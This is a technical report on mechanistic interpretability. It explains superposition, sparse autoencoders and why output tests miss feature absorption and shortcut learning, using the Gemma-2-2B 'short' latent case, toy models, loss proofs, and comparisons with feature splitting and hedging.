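# Feature absorption and shortcut learning: two failures that output tests do not show

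## Models, features and the dictionaries used to read them

Feature absorption and shortcut learning are two faults that researchers encounter in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks' internal computations relate to their behaviour. Feature absorption is a fault in the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into parts that a person can read. It occurs when a part that appears to track a concept does not activate on some inputs that contain the concept. Shortcut learning is a fault in the network itself, which answers correctly by using a cue that happens to accompany the right answer. People who look only at the network's outputs can miss either fault, though for different reasons.

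### Activations and features

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a non-linear function, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each output coordinate of a layer's linear step is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. Together these values form a point in what *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) calls activation space, which has one dimension per neuron. In transformers, the design behind current language models, researchers often read the residual stream, a running total for each token (a word or piece of a word) to which every layer adds its result.

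A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this word starts with S". The convenient arrangement would be one neuron per feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observe that in large language models such tidy neurons seem to be rare, and that many neurons respond to unrelated mixtures of inputs. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues instead treat a feature as a direction in activation space, which may cut across many neurons. When several features are present, the activation x is the sum of their directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature:

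x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength on this input. Only the step from features to activation is a plain sum. Recognising French, for example, may take complex non-linear computation in earlier layers.

This is a modelling assumption, and the evidence for it is mixed. Simple linear tools find many features, and adding a feature's direction to the activations often shifts the output as expected. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes representations of days, months and years that lie on circles in two-dimensional planes, although correlated one-dimensional features could also produce a circle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that linear directions are a useful approximation in some settings. The field also has no settled definition of a feature.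 Elhage and colleagues consider three and tentatively define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The lack of a settled definition matters because anyone who claims that a tool has missed a feature assumes there is some fact about which features the model has.

### Superposition

In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can be at right angles to one another. A network may still represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a reading along one direction also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is present.

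Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours. Red is at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87), so three features share two dimensions at angles of 120 degrees. Pure red at full strength is the point (1, 0). Taking the dot product of that point with each direction reads the features back, giving 1 for red and −0.5 each for green and blue. The negative values are interference, and ReLU sets them to zero, which correctly leaves only red. Shi and colleagues show that this recovery is exact at any strength as long as only one feature is present.

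Adding green at full strength moves the point to (0.5, 0.87). The readings are now 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so red and green both register, but at half their true strength. When all three colours are equally present, the directions cancel to (0, 0), which is also the point for black, so no method of reading can separate the two cases. In a less obvious example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, a dark red (one third red, nothing else) and a salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue) both land on (0.33, 0). If at most two colours are ever present together, each point corresponds to only one mixture.

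Superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are present on any one input. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, the network represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

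The experimenters chose the features in these toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it, because they can occur without superposition. Shi and colleagues show this by taking two features on two perpendicular axes and rotating the pair by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular, so they don't overlap.

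### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer does hold more features than dimensions, describing it takes a list of directions longer than the number of neurons. An SAE is a small separate network that learns such a list from examples. It receives a copy of an activation x from one place in the model and performs two steps, here in the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline:

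z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The first line is the encoder. Its matrix E and constants c turn the activation into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the activation by starting from the constants b and adding the columns of the matrix D, each multiplied by the matching entry of z. The columns of D form the dictionary, which can be very large. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million columns on the activations of GPT-4.

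Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small across a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left term is the squared reconstruction error. The right term penalizes the total activity in z, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. The calculation uses no labels or measure of meaning, and it does not require the encoder and decoder to agree. The encoder determines which inputs a unit fires on, and the decoder determines the direction the unit contributes. A unit can therefore fire on fewer inputs than its direction would suggest, as happens in feature absorption.

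Each entry of z is called a latent. Much early work used "feature" both for these units and for the properties that the model itself represents. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al., 2024), which presents a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses separate terms. This leaves open whether a given latent matches a feature at all, which the older usage assumed. In practice, a person or another model inspects the inputs on which a latent fires most strongly and gives it a label, such as "starts with S", which is a conjecture about how the latent behaves on all other inputs.

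### Measures of sparsity

Two measures describe how sparse a list of latents is. L0 is the number of active latents, and L1 is the sum of their activations. If the only non-zero entries of z are 3 and 0.5, L0 is 2 and L1 is 3.5.

Designers want a low L0, but a count changes in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent, the standard training method, can't minimize it directly. The L1 penalty in the loss above is a workable substitute with side effects. It penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence, which biases every active latent towards zero. Training could also lower L1 without any gain in sparsity, by shrinking z and lengthening the columns of D to compensate, so designers usually fix the length of each column at one.

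Gao and colleagues instead use TopK, which drops the penalty, keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. This lets the designer choose L0 directly. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold and penalises L0 itself. Because L0 has no usable gradient, training relies on an approximate one.

In any design, fewer active latents generally mean a worse reconstruction. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports squared errors for JumpReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The error was 3.34 with an average of 19 active latents per token, 1.98 with 75, and 0.12 with 626. Good scores on both sparsity and reconstruction do not prove that a dictionary is readable. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct perfectly with one active latent per input, by having a direction for every possible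 activation, and would reveal no structure.

### Probes and ablation

To build a probe, a researcher names a property in advance, collects activations from inputs with and without it, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. A linear probe classifies using a weighted sum of the activations, usually fitted by logistic regression. A k-sparse probe may use at most k neurons or latents, which shows how concentrated the information is. Gurnee and colleagues developed several ways of choosing those k in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues use one of them in *A is for Absorption* (2024), the paper that named feature absorption. They train a probe with an L1 penalty on its weights, keep the k latents with the largest weights, and train a new probe on those alone. With k = 1, the probe tests whether a single latent is enough to classify the inputs.

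A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues note that even untrained networks with random weights make broad families of properties linearly readable. A linear probe can also do poorly when the information is present. In Shi and colleagues' smallest example, a single dimension stores two rare features at opposite ends. The best linear probe explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, while a probe with a ReLU approaches a perfect score.

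Ablation tests whether a model uses a particular neuron, latent or direction. The researcher removes it during a run and measures the change in the output. Chanin and colleagues ask a model for the first letter of a word, set one latent to zero, and track the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. A large drop indicates that the answer depended on the latent. The effects can be small. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing one neuron that detects French text raised the prediction loss by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion.

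The reconstruction x̂ is never perfect, so replacing x with it would change the model's run even before any latent was ablated. Chanin and colleagues therefore add the error, x − x̂, back to the reconstruction. With every latent in place, the sum is exactly x, and setting latent i to zero subtracts only that latent's contribution, which is its activation times its column of D.

### Output tests

An output test involves running the model on a finite set of inputs and examining only the outputs. Benchmarks and red-teaming, in which people search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour, are both output tests. Such tests are fast and cheap, and developers use them to judge most systems. This requires inferring how the model behaves on all other inputs from its behaviour on the test inputs, and the strength of that inference depends heavily on where the test inputs come from.

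The usual procedure is to collect examples, split them at random, train on one part and test on the rest. The test examples are new to the model, but they come from the same source as the training examples and share their coincidental patterns. Suppose every favourable film review in a collection has a star rating and no unfavourable one does. A model that has learned to detect stars will score as well on the test reviews as one that has learned to recognise praise. Testing on reviews from a publication that prints no stars, or on unfavourable reviews with stars added, would tell the two models apart.

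Barez and colleagues point out that two models may give the same outputs for the same inputs but run different computations, one robust and the other brittle. A high score on held-out data therefore supports a claim about how a model handles inputs of the same kind. A developer who wants to make claims about other kinds of input needs either a test set from a different source or some knowledge of the computation.

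### Errors in the dictionary and errors in the model

Let x again be the activation that an SAE takes as input, and let F be the rest of the model's computation, so that the output is F(x). The SAE computes z and x̂ from a copy of x, and neither is used in computing F(x). Replacing the SAE with a worse one, or deleting it, therefore leaves the output unchanged on every input. If a latent labelled "starts with S" fails to fire on "short", the description of the model is wrong, but the model spells as well as it did before, so no output test of the model can detect the error.

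A shortcut is part of the model's computation, either in the layers that produce x or in F. The star-detecting model gives the intended outputs on reviews where stars and praise occur together, and wrong outputs on reviews where they don't. An output test with the right inputs would expose the shortcut, but it is hard to know which inputs those are.

The phrase "behaviour unchanged" covers two comparisons. For absorption, it means that a model behaves identically on all inputs before and after someone attaches an SAE, because attaching the SAE doesn't change the model. For a shortcut, it means that the actual model behaves like the one its designer intended, which is true only while the cue still predicts the right answer.

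The claim about absorption holds only while the SAE reads activations without changing them. Researchers also test dictionaries by feeding x̂ to the rest of the model in place of x, which lets the SAE's errors affect the output. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with their largest SAE, its prediction loss rose to that of a model with 10 per cent of GPT-4's training compute. The same SAE scored 98.2 per cent on an older measure, which compares the rise in loss with the much larger rise caused by setting the whole activation to zero. In the Gemma-2-2B figures, the rise in loss ranged from 0.579 with 19 active latents to 0.007 with 626. Even this substitution test can miss absorption. On "short", the "starts with S" latent is inactive, but the latent for the word itself supplies the "starts with S" direction, so x̂ can be just as accurate. Substitution measures whether the dictionary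 as a whole carries the information that the model needs, so a dictionary can pass even when one of its latents is inactive on inputs that its label plainly covers.

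## What feature absorption is and why sparse training causes it

### Definition

Some features imply others. The word "short" starts with S, so a model that represents both properties will represent "starts with S" whenever it represents "short". Chanin and colleagues call such a pair a hierarchy, in which "starts with S" is the parent feature and "short" is the child. The parent also occurs without the child, in words such as "ship".

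Ideally, a dictionary would have one latent for each feature. The parent's and child's latents would both fire on "short", but only the parent's would fire on "ship".

In feature absorption, the parent's latent has a decoder column that points along the parent's direction, and it fires on most inputs that contain the parent, but not on those that also contain the child. The child's latent fires on those inputs, and its decoder column contains the parent's direction as well as the child's own, so it has absorbed the parent feature. The reconstruction can be as accurate as it would be without absorption.

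The last condition separates absorption from an ordinary miss. A "starts with S" latent might fail to activate on a word because its threshold is too high, or because the model doesn't represent the word's first letter. In absorption, the model does represent the first letter and the SAE reconstructs it, but through a latent with a different label. Chanin and colleagues treat absorption as a harmful form of feature splitting, in which a larger SAE has several narrower latents in place of one general latent in a smaller SAE.

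An SAE's encoder and decoder weights can differ, so the parent's latent can contribute "starts with S" to the reconstruction while its encoder detects "starts with S, and is not 'short'". The encoder row can do this by subtracting the activation along the "short" direction from the activation along the "starts with S" direction. The result is positive on "ship", but on "short" the two parts cancel and the latent's output is zero. An SAE with tied weights, in which each encoder row must equal the matching decoder column, could not form this particular mismatch.

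### The word "short" in Gemma 2

Chanin and colleagues presented the best-documented case at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. They prompted Gemma-2-2B to give the first letter of a word and studied its activations with the public Gemma Scope SAEs. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, then looked for the latent whose encoder row had the highest cosine similarity to the probe's direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

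One of these SAEs reads the residual stream at layer 3 and has about 16,000 latents, with an average of 59 active. Its latent 6510 detects words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision (the share of a detector's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases on which it fires), and its maximum is 1. In a prompt with a series of S-words, latent 6510 fired on all of them except "short". The probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it, so the information is present in the activation.

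On "short", latent 1085 activates instead of latent 6510. It responds to variants of that one word, including "SHORT". Its decoder column has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510, so someone searching the dictionary for spelling latents could easily miss it. But it activates about five times as strongly as latent 6510. (This must refer to latent 6510's activation on other S-words, since its activation on "short" is zero.) A latent contributes its activation times its decoder column, so latent 1085 adds about as much "starts with S" on "short" as latent 6510 adds on other S-words.

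Chanin and colleagues then tested whether this contribution affects the answer by ablating each latent in turn. Ablating latent 1085 lowered the model's relative score for S by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. But the ablation also removes whatever else latent 1085 carries about the word "short", so this result alone doesn't show that spelling matters. They therefore repeated the ablation with the probe direction projected out, so that it removed everything in the latent's contribution except the part along "starts with S". This second ablation had no significant effect.

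Together, the two ablations are strong evidence of absorption for the word "short". Latent 1085 belongs to the SAE, so ablating it meant removing a vector from Gemma's activation. Gemma's answer depended on the part of that vector along the "starts with S" direction, which latent 6510 supplies for other S-words. The irregularity is therefore in how the SAE divides up the activation, and there is no sign that Gemma handles "short" in a special way. Chanin and colleagues devised an absorption rate to measure how often this happens across words, letters and SAEs.

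Absorption also affects anyone who uses latents to change a model's behaviour. Switching off latent 6510 to suppress the letter S would do nothing on "short", where it is already off. In a related experiment, Chanin and colleagues zeroed the latent for a word's true first letter and activated the latent for another letter. At layers 7 to 9, the best SAEs produced a substantial change on average, but some words switched completely and others did not respond. Absorption would produce that pattern, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other causes.

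### A toy model with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of Gemma 2, so Chanin and colleagues built an artificial case with features they chose themselves. They represented four features as perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was present on 25 per cent of inputs and the other three on 5 per cent each, always at strength 1. Each input was the sum of the vectors for the features present. They trained an SAE on 100 million of these inputs, using four latents and a light L1 penalty.

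When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly, with one latent for each feature and a matching encoder row and decoder column. The researchers then made one of the rare features a "child" of the common feature, its "parent", so that the child could occur only where the parent was present. The child still appeared on 5 per cent of inputs, so it now accompanied one in five appearances of the parent.

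The SAE trained on these inputs showed absorption. The parent's latent kept a decoder column along the parent's direction but stopped firing whenever the child was present. The child's latent contributed the sum of both directions. The two unrelated features each kept a clean latent.

This result excludes several other explanations for a gap like the one in latent 6510. The feature directions did not overlap, so they could not interfere with each other. The SAE had as many latents as there were features, so it had enough to represent each one. The inputs contained no noise. The child feature was no rarer than before, and only the pattern of co-occurrence had changed.

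That pattern matters because it reduces the number of ways the parent and child can occur, ignoring the two unrelated features. When parent and child are independent, three combinations occur: the parent alone, the child alone, and both together. Two latents cannot provide a separate column for each combination, and the SAE learned one column for the parent and one for the child, which can be combined to build all three. Under the hierarchy, the child never occurs alone, so only two combinations remain. Two latents can give each its own column, one along the parent and one along the sum of parent and child.

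### Why absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues also give a proof. Let f₁ now stand for the direction of the parent and f₂ for the direction of the child, both of length one and at right angles. The proof considers a family of SAEs that differ only in a number δ, which runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

encoder rows: f₁ − δf₂ and f₂

decoder columns: f₁ and f₂ + δf₁

There are no added constants. If neither feature is present, the input and the reconstruction are both zero. If only the parent is present, the input is f₁, the first latent has activation 1 and the second has 0, and the reconstruction is f₁. If both are present, the input is f₁ + f₂. The first latent then has activation 1 − δ and the second has 1, so the reconstruction is

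(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The terms in δ cancel, so reconstruction is perfect at every value of δ. Only the sparsity penalty in the loss depends on δ.

Let p₁₁ be the share of inputs that contain both features and p₁₀ the share that contain only the parent. The L1 of the two latents is 2 − δ on the first kind of input and 1 on the second, so on average it is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

This average falls steadily as δ rises. In the toy model, where p₁₁ is 0.05 and p₁₀ is 0.20, it falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Any positive λ, however small, therefore favours absorption.

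The proof omits a complication. The column f₂ + δf₁ gets longer as δ rises, and a longer column needs a smaller activation to make the same contribution. Some of the fall from 0.30 to 0.25 might therefore come from the rescaling loophole that designers close by fixing column lengths, and that *Jumping Ahead* (2024), the paper that introduced JumpReLU SAEs, also describes. With columns of length one, the child's latent needs an activation of √(1 + δ²) to make the same contribution, and the average L1 becomes

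p₁₁[(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)] + p₁₀

This still falls at every step from δ = 0 to δ = 1, but only to about 0.271. Absorption still gives the lower value, with a reduction of 0.029 instead of 0.05.

An L0 penalty behaves differently because it counts active latents regardless of their strength. When both features are present, two latents are active at every δ below 1, so the penalty falls only when the parent's latent reaches zero.

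| δ | Average L1, as in the proof | Average L1, columns of length one | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.281 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.271 | 0.25 |

This difference matters for the word "short" because the SAEs in *Gemma Scope* use an L0 penalty. Full absorption lowers their loss too, but the proof's argument that every small step towards absorption lowers the loss does not apply to them. The JumpReLU threshold makes the last step somewhat easier. The parent's latent switches off as soon as 1 − δ drops below its threshold, which adds a squared error of (1 − δ)² for the missing part of the parent's direction. The proof does not explain how training with an L0 penalty leads to absorption.

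The proof also compares only the members of one family of weights, and Chanin and colleagues acknowledge this by stating their conclusion for an SAE that learns weights of that form. For two features and perfect reconstruction, a short argument shows that no other pair of latents can do better than full absorption. If every decoder column has length one, the activations that rebuild an input must add up to at least the input's length, just as a route made of straight pieces cannot be shorter than the direct line. The input has length 1 when the parent is active alone and √2 when parent and child are active together, so the average L1 cannot be below p₁₀ + √2p₁₁. This minimum is 0.271 in the toy model, and full absorption reaches it. The average L0 cannot be below 0.25, because every non-zero input needs at least one active latent, and full absorption reaches that minimum too.

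Other assumptions are harder to remove. The proof requires features of fixed strength, a child feature that never occurs without its parent, feature directions at right angles, and other latents that already handle all other features perfectly. In a real layer, directions probably overlap. An encoder row that subtracts "short" would then also subtract a little of every feature whose direction overlaps with "short". The proof does not show whether absorption would still lower the training loss in that case.

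*C²R* (2026), which proposes a new training objective for SAEs, attributes absorption more broadly to how standard objectives measure sparsity on each input separately. This fits the calculation above, where absorption reduces activity on "short" without increasing the loss on "ship". No term in the loss penalizes the "starts with S" latent for treating the two words differently.

### A second meaning of the word

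Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive an exact condition for absorption under an L0 penalty, but they use the word for a different event. They consider a family such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as children. Each child's direction is the shared parent direction plus a residual of length α that belongs to that child alone. Suppose k children are present at once. A dictionary of children reconstructs the input perfectly and pays a penalty of λk. A dictionary that contains only the parent direction pays a penalty of λ, plus a squared error of α²k for the residuals it leaves out. The second dictionary is at least as cheap when

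λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 1 and two children present, the threshold is λ = 2. Zhang and colleagues compared the losses directly in 30 artificial settings, and the switch came within 15 per cent of the predicted value in all of them. They also trained TopK SAEs in 16 settings. In 12, the switch came within one step of the predicted number of active latents. In the other four, the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for the residuals.

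In this sense of absorption, the parent absorbs the children and the dictionary loses information. Chanin and colleagues introduced a different sense, in which the child absorbs the parent without any loss in the reconstruction. A designer could avoid losing the children by keeping λ below the threshold, but a strict hierarchy favours absorption of the parent at any positive λ. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three notions of absorption in the literature and caution that reconciling claims across them is not trivial. From here on, this report uses the word only as Chanin and colleagues do.

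### Partial absorption

Features in a real model are unlikely to appear always at the same strength. Chanin and colleagues repeated the hierarchical toy model with some variation in the strength of the parent, and recorded how the two latents responded:

| Strength of parent | Strength of child | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
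| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

This is called partial absorption. The child's latent contributes parent and child in a fixed proportion, so the parent's latent fires weakly to supply whatever part of the parent's direction is missing. The figures fit this account closely. If the child's column has length one, an activation of 1.27 that supplies 1.00 of the child's direction also supplies about 0.78 of the parent's. The shortfall is then 0.22 when the parent's true strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. At 0.75 there is no shortfall, and the parent's latent does not fire.

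Partial absorption makes the parent's latent an unreliable measure of the parent's strength, even when the latent fires. An activation of 0.12 would suggest that the parent is barely present, when its actual strength is 0.90. Whether the latent fires at all depends on how strong the parent is on that input. An analyst who treats any activity as a detection would catch the parent in the second and third rows of the table but miss it in the fourth, while one who ignores weak activity would miss it in all three. The absorption rate that Chanin and colleagues use for language models excludes these weak activations because it counts only cases where the latent does not fire at all.

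Absorption also occurs when the hierarchy is imperfect. In another variant, the child occurred with the parent 95 per cent of the time and alone the other 5 per cent. The parent's latent had an activation of 1.00 when the parent occurred alone and 0.67 when both occurred, because the child's latent supplied about a third of the parent's direction. The child's latent also added some of that direction when the child occurred alone, so the reconstruction contained some of the parent feature even though the input did not.

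The family of weights from the proof shows why training would accept this error. When the child occurs alone, its latent adds δf₁ by mistake, for a squared error of δ². Let p₀₁ be the share of such inputs. Compared with no absorption, the loss changes by

p₀₁δ² − λp₁₁δ

For a small enough δ the second term is larger, because squaring a small number makes it much smaller. A little absorption therefore lowers the loss, and the best amount is λp₁₁ / 2p₀₁, up to the maximum of 1. This amount rises with the penalty and with the ratio of joint appearances to solitary ones. That ratio is 19 in the 95 per cent variant. It is one third in the independent version of the toy model, where the penalty is so light that the best amount is too small to notice. A trained SAE is not confined to this family, so the formula gives the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

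This puts more features at risk, because many pairs of concepts occur together far more often than apart, even though few form a hierarchy as strict as a word and its first letter.

### Absorption without an L1 penalty

The proof relies on the L1 penalty, so Chanin and colleagues tested whether absorption also occurs without it. They used a BatchTopK SAE, a variant of TopK that keeps the k × B largest activations across a batch of B inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others.

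They used a larger toy model with 12 features at right angles to each other. The parent was present on 40 per cent of inputs and the child on 60 per cent of those. Each of the other ten features occurred independently on 15 per cent of inputs. The value of k is 2 in their text but 12 in a caption. I think 2 is more plausible, because an average input contains 2.14 features and a limit of 12 would hardly restrict anything. The trained SAE showed clear absorption between the parent's latent and the child's.

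When the number of active latents is fixed, absorption can improve reconstruction. If one latent can represent parent and child together, the SAE can use the spare activation for another feature, in the same input or elsewhere in the batch, which lowers the total reconstruction error. With L1, absorption lowers the sparsity penalty instead. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in L1 and TopK SAEs trained on small language models, so the effect is not limited to toy models or to the JumpReLU design of Gemma Scope.

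### From the lowest loss to trained dictionaries

The proof and the bound identify the dictionary with the lowest loss, but training does not always find it. Levine's (2026) survey *Math for AI safety* describes classical results in dictionary learning under which the true dictionary is the only possible one, apart from the order and scale of its columns. These results require exactly sparse inputs and well-spread combinations of features. Network activations violate these conditions because their features co-occur. The results therefore do not rule out absorption in networks, though this does not establish that absorption will happen.

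Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, directly compared theory with training. A related research agenda by Levine contains a proof that, for two nested features under an L1 penalty, the best dictionary has one column along the parent and one along the sum of parent and child, which is full absorption. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty and columns of length one on a much larger problem, with 256 features in 64 dimensions. The share of features arranged in parent-child pairs ranged from none to all.

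None of the 200 SAEs recovered the full set of features, and none learned even one column that met the test for a sum of two features. They reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but most of their columns did not clearly resemble a feature or a sum of features. For a typical feature, the closest column had a cosine similarity of between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting, while Plascencia required 0.95 for a match. The SAEs' codes were also 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. Plascencia tried doubling the length of training in one setting, and it made almost no difference. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more common optimization procedure, also failed to recover the full set of features or learn any sums.

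These results don't contradict the "short" case. About eight features were present at once in only 64 dimensions, which is much more crowded than in Chanin and colleagues' toy model, and the SAEs had the simplest design. Absorption requires latents that line up with features, and very few did here. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of hierarchy, because the children in nested pairs were 32 times rarer than the other features. But it does show that we can't predict what training will produce from a theorem about the lowest loss. Evidence that SAEs absorb features in language models therefore has to come from inspecting trained SAEs, as it does for latents 6510 and 1085.

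Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) offer a different theory in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, based on partial minima. These are settings where training can get stuck because neither the encoder nor the decoder can improve while the other stays fixed. In their example, a general "dog" latent should fire for every breed. They prove that if an encoder can produce that pattern, another encoder can produce one in which a single breed, such as the Border Collie, has its own latent and the "dog" latent fires only for the other breeds. They also prove that patterns of this general kind have partial minima with a loss above zero.

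On this account, training gets stuck in absorption and misses a better solution, whereas for Chanin and colleagues absorption is the solution with the lower loss. If training is getting stuck, better optimization should reduce absorption, and Tang and colleagues propose steering some latents towards known directions during training. If absorption is the optimum, better optimization will produce more of it, so the objective or the architecture has to change.

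The toy model supports the second view. Its four-feature problem was simple enough for the SAE to solve perfectly when the features were independent, and the hierarchical version led to absorption at the lowest L1 that perfect reconstruction allows. The theory of Tang and colleagues is also less suited to the "short" case. It approximates the loss by considering features one at a time, and it treats a parent as a group of sub-concepts with no direction of its own. It therefore leaves out the cases where parent and child appear together, which are the reason absorption lowers the loss in the proof. Both mechanisms could still operate in a large SAE, where training rarely reaches the lowest possible loss.

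## How absorption differs from splitting, hedging and other dictionary errors

When a latent does not fire on an input that its label covers, absorption is one possible cause. The dictionary may instead have split the concept between two latents, or the latent's threshold may be too high. A different error occurs when a latent fires on the right inputs but points in the wrong direction. Distinguishing these errors is useful because a change to the SAE that reduces one can make another worse.

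### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace one general latent. Chanin and colleagues found an example in a Gemma Scope SAE that reads layer 0 and has about 16,000 latents, of which 105 are active on average. Two of its latents align with the probe for words starting with L. Latent 7112 fires on a lower-case "l" and latent 7657 on a capital "L".

"A is for Absorption" detects splits with k-sparse probes. If adding a latent to the probe raises F1 by more than 0.03, that latent counts as part of a split. For the letter L, F1 jumps when the probe goes from one latent to two, because each latent misses the words that the other covers. For N, one latent does about as well as two. The 0.03 threshold was chosen by inspection, after clear splits were found to raise F1 by 0.05 to 0.1.

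A split like this usually does little harm. The two L latents together cover the concept, and a researcher who searches for latents that align with the probe finds both. Anyone who wants a single "starts with L" detector can combine them. By contrast, a researcher using the same search could easily miss latent 1085, which covers "short" in place of latent 6510.

Full absorption amounts to splitting when the child features cover every appearance of the parent. Suppose "starts with L" is a parent feature and its upper-case and lower-case versions are the children. Every word that starts with L contains one child or the other, so if both fully absorbed the parent, its latent would never fire and only the two narrow latents would remain. Absorption misleads people when the children cover only some of the parent's appearances, because the parent's latent then survives with a label that is too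 broad.

### Feature hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies SAEs with fewer latents than there are features. Ideally, each latent would represent one feature and ignore features that have no latent. In feature hedging, the latent mixes in part of a correlated feature, because reconstructing both imperfectly can give a lower squared error than reconstructing one perfectly.

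Their simplest case has a parent f₁, a child f₂ at right angles to it, and an SAE with a single latent. The encoder and decoder share one direction of length one, which tilts from f₁ towards f₂ by an angle θ. With p₁₀ again the share of inputs that contain the parent alone and p₁₁ the share that contain both, the average squared error is

p₁₀ sin²θ + p₁₁(1 − sin 2θ)

At θ = 0 the latent matches the parent exactly, and the error is p₁₁ because the SAE misses the child whenever it appears. A small tilt adds about p₁₀θ² to the error and removes about 2p₁₁θ. The reduction is larger when θ is small, so the error falls as the latent tilts away from the parent. The error is lowest where tan 2θ = 2p₁₁/p₁₀.

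Chanin and colleagues plotted this curve for p₁₀ = 0.3 and p₁₁ = 0.1. The formula gives a minimum at 17 degrees, where the error is 0.070 instead of 0.100. Swapping the two values moves the minimum to 40 degrees, where the error is 0.046 instead of 0.300. An L1 penalty of λ = 0.1 makes almost no difference, because the latent fires on the same inputs whether or not it tilts.

Training produced the same result. The parent was present on 25 per cent of inputs and the child on 5 per cent, as in the toy model of absorption. The single latent learned about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent, close to the formula's 0.24, and the mixture was roughly the same in the encoder and the decoder. When each feature has its own latent, inputs like these lead to absorption instead, and the parent's encoder row contains a negative amount of the child rather than the positive amount seen in hedging.

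Hedging doesn't require a hierarchy. In another test, f₂ was present on 20 per cent of the inputs with f₁ and 10 per cent of those without it. The latent mixed the two features when the penalty λ was 0.001. Mixing made it fire on extra inputs, so raising λ to 0.1 prevented it. When the correlation was negative, the latent learned a negative amount of f₂, and a stronger penalty did not prevent this. An SAE with two latents recovered both features perfectly in both cases.

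To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unextended copy. If an old latent had been hedging, its decoder column should lose some of the direction that a new latent now covers. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, this effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still above zero at 65,536. In a separate trial with one added latent, the new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent whose decoder column lost the most of that direction tracks "rel", the HTML attribute used mainly in such links.

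The measure subtracts the movement along random directions, which is a lenient baseline. Activations vary more in some directions than in others, so columns might drift towards new latents for reasons unrelated to hedging. The small values in wide SAEs are therefore weak evidence of hedging, but the steep fall with width is what we would expect from it.

### Too few active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if its L0, the average number of latents active per input, is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a toy model in *Sparse but Wrong* with 50 perpendicular features, random correlations between them, and an average of 11 present on each input. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. Every latent was a mixture when L0 was 5, while at 18 some were mixtures but many were correct.

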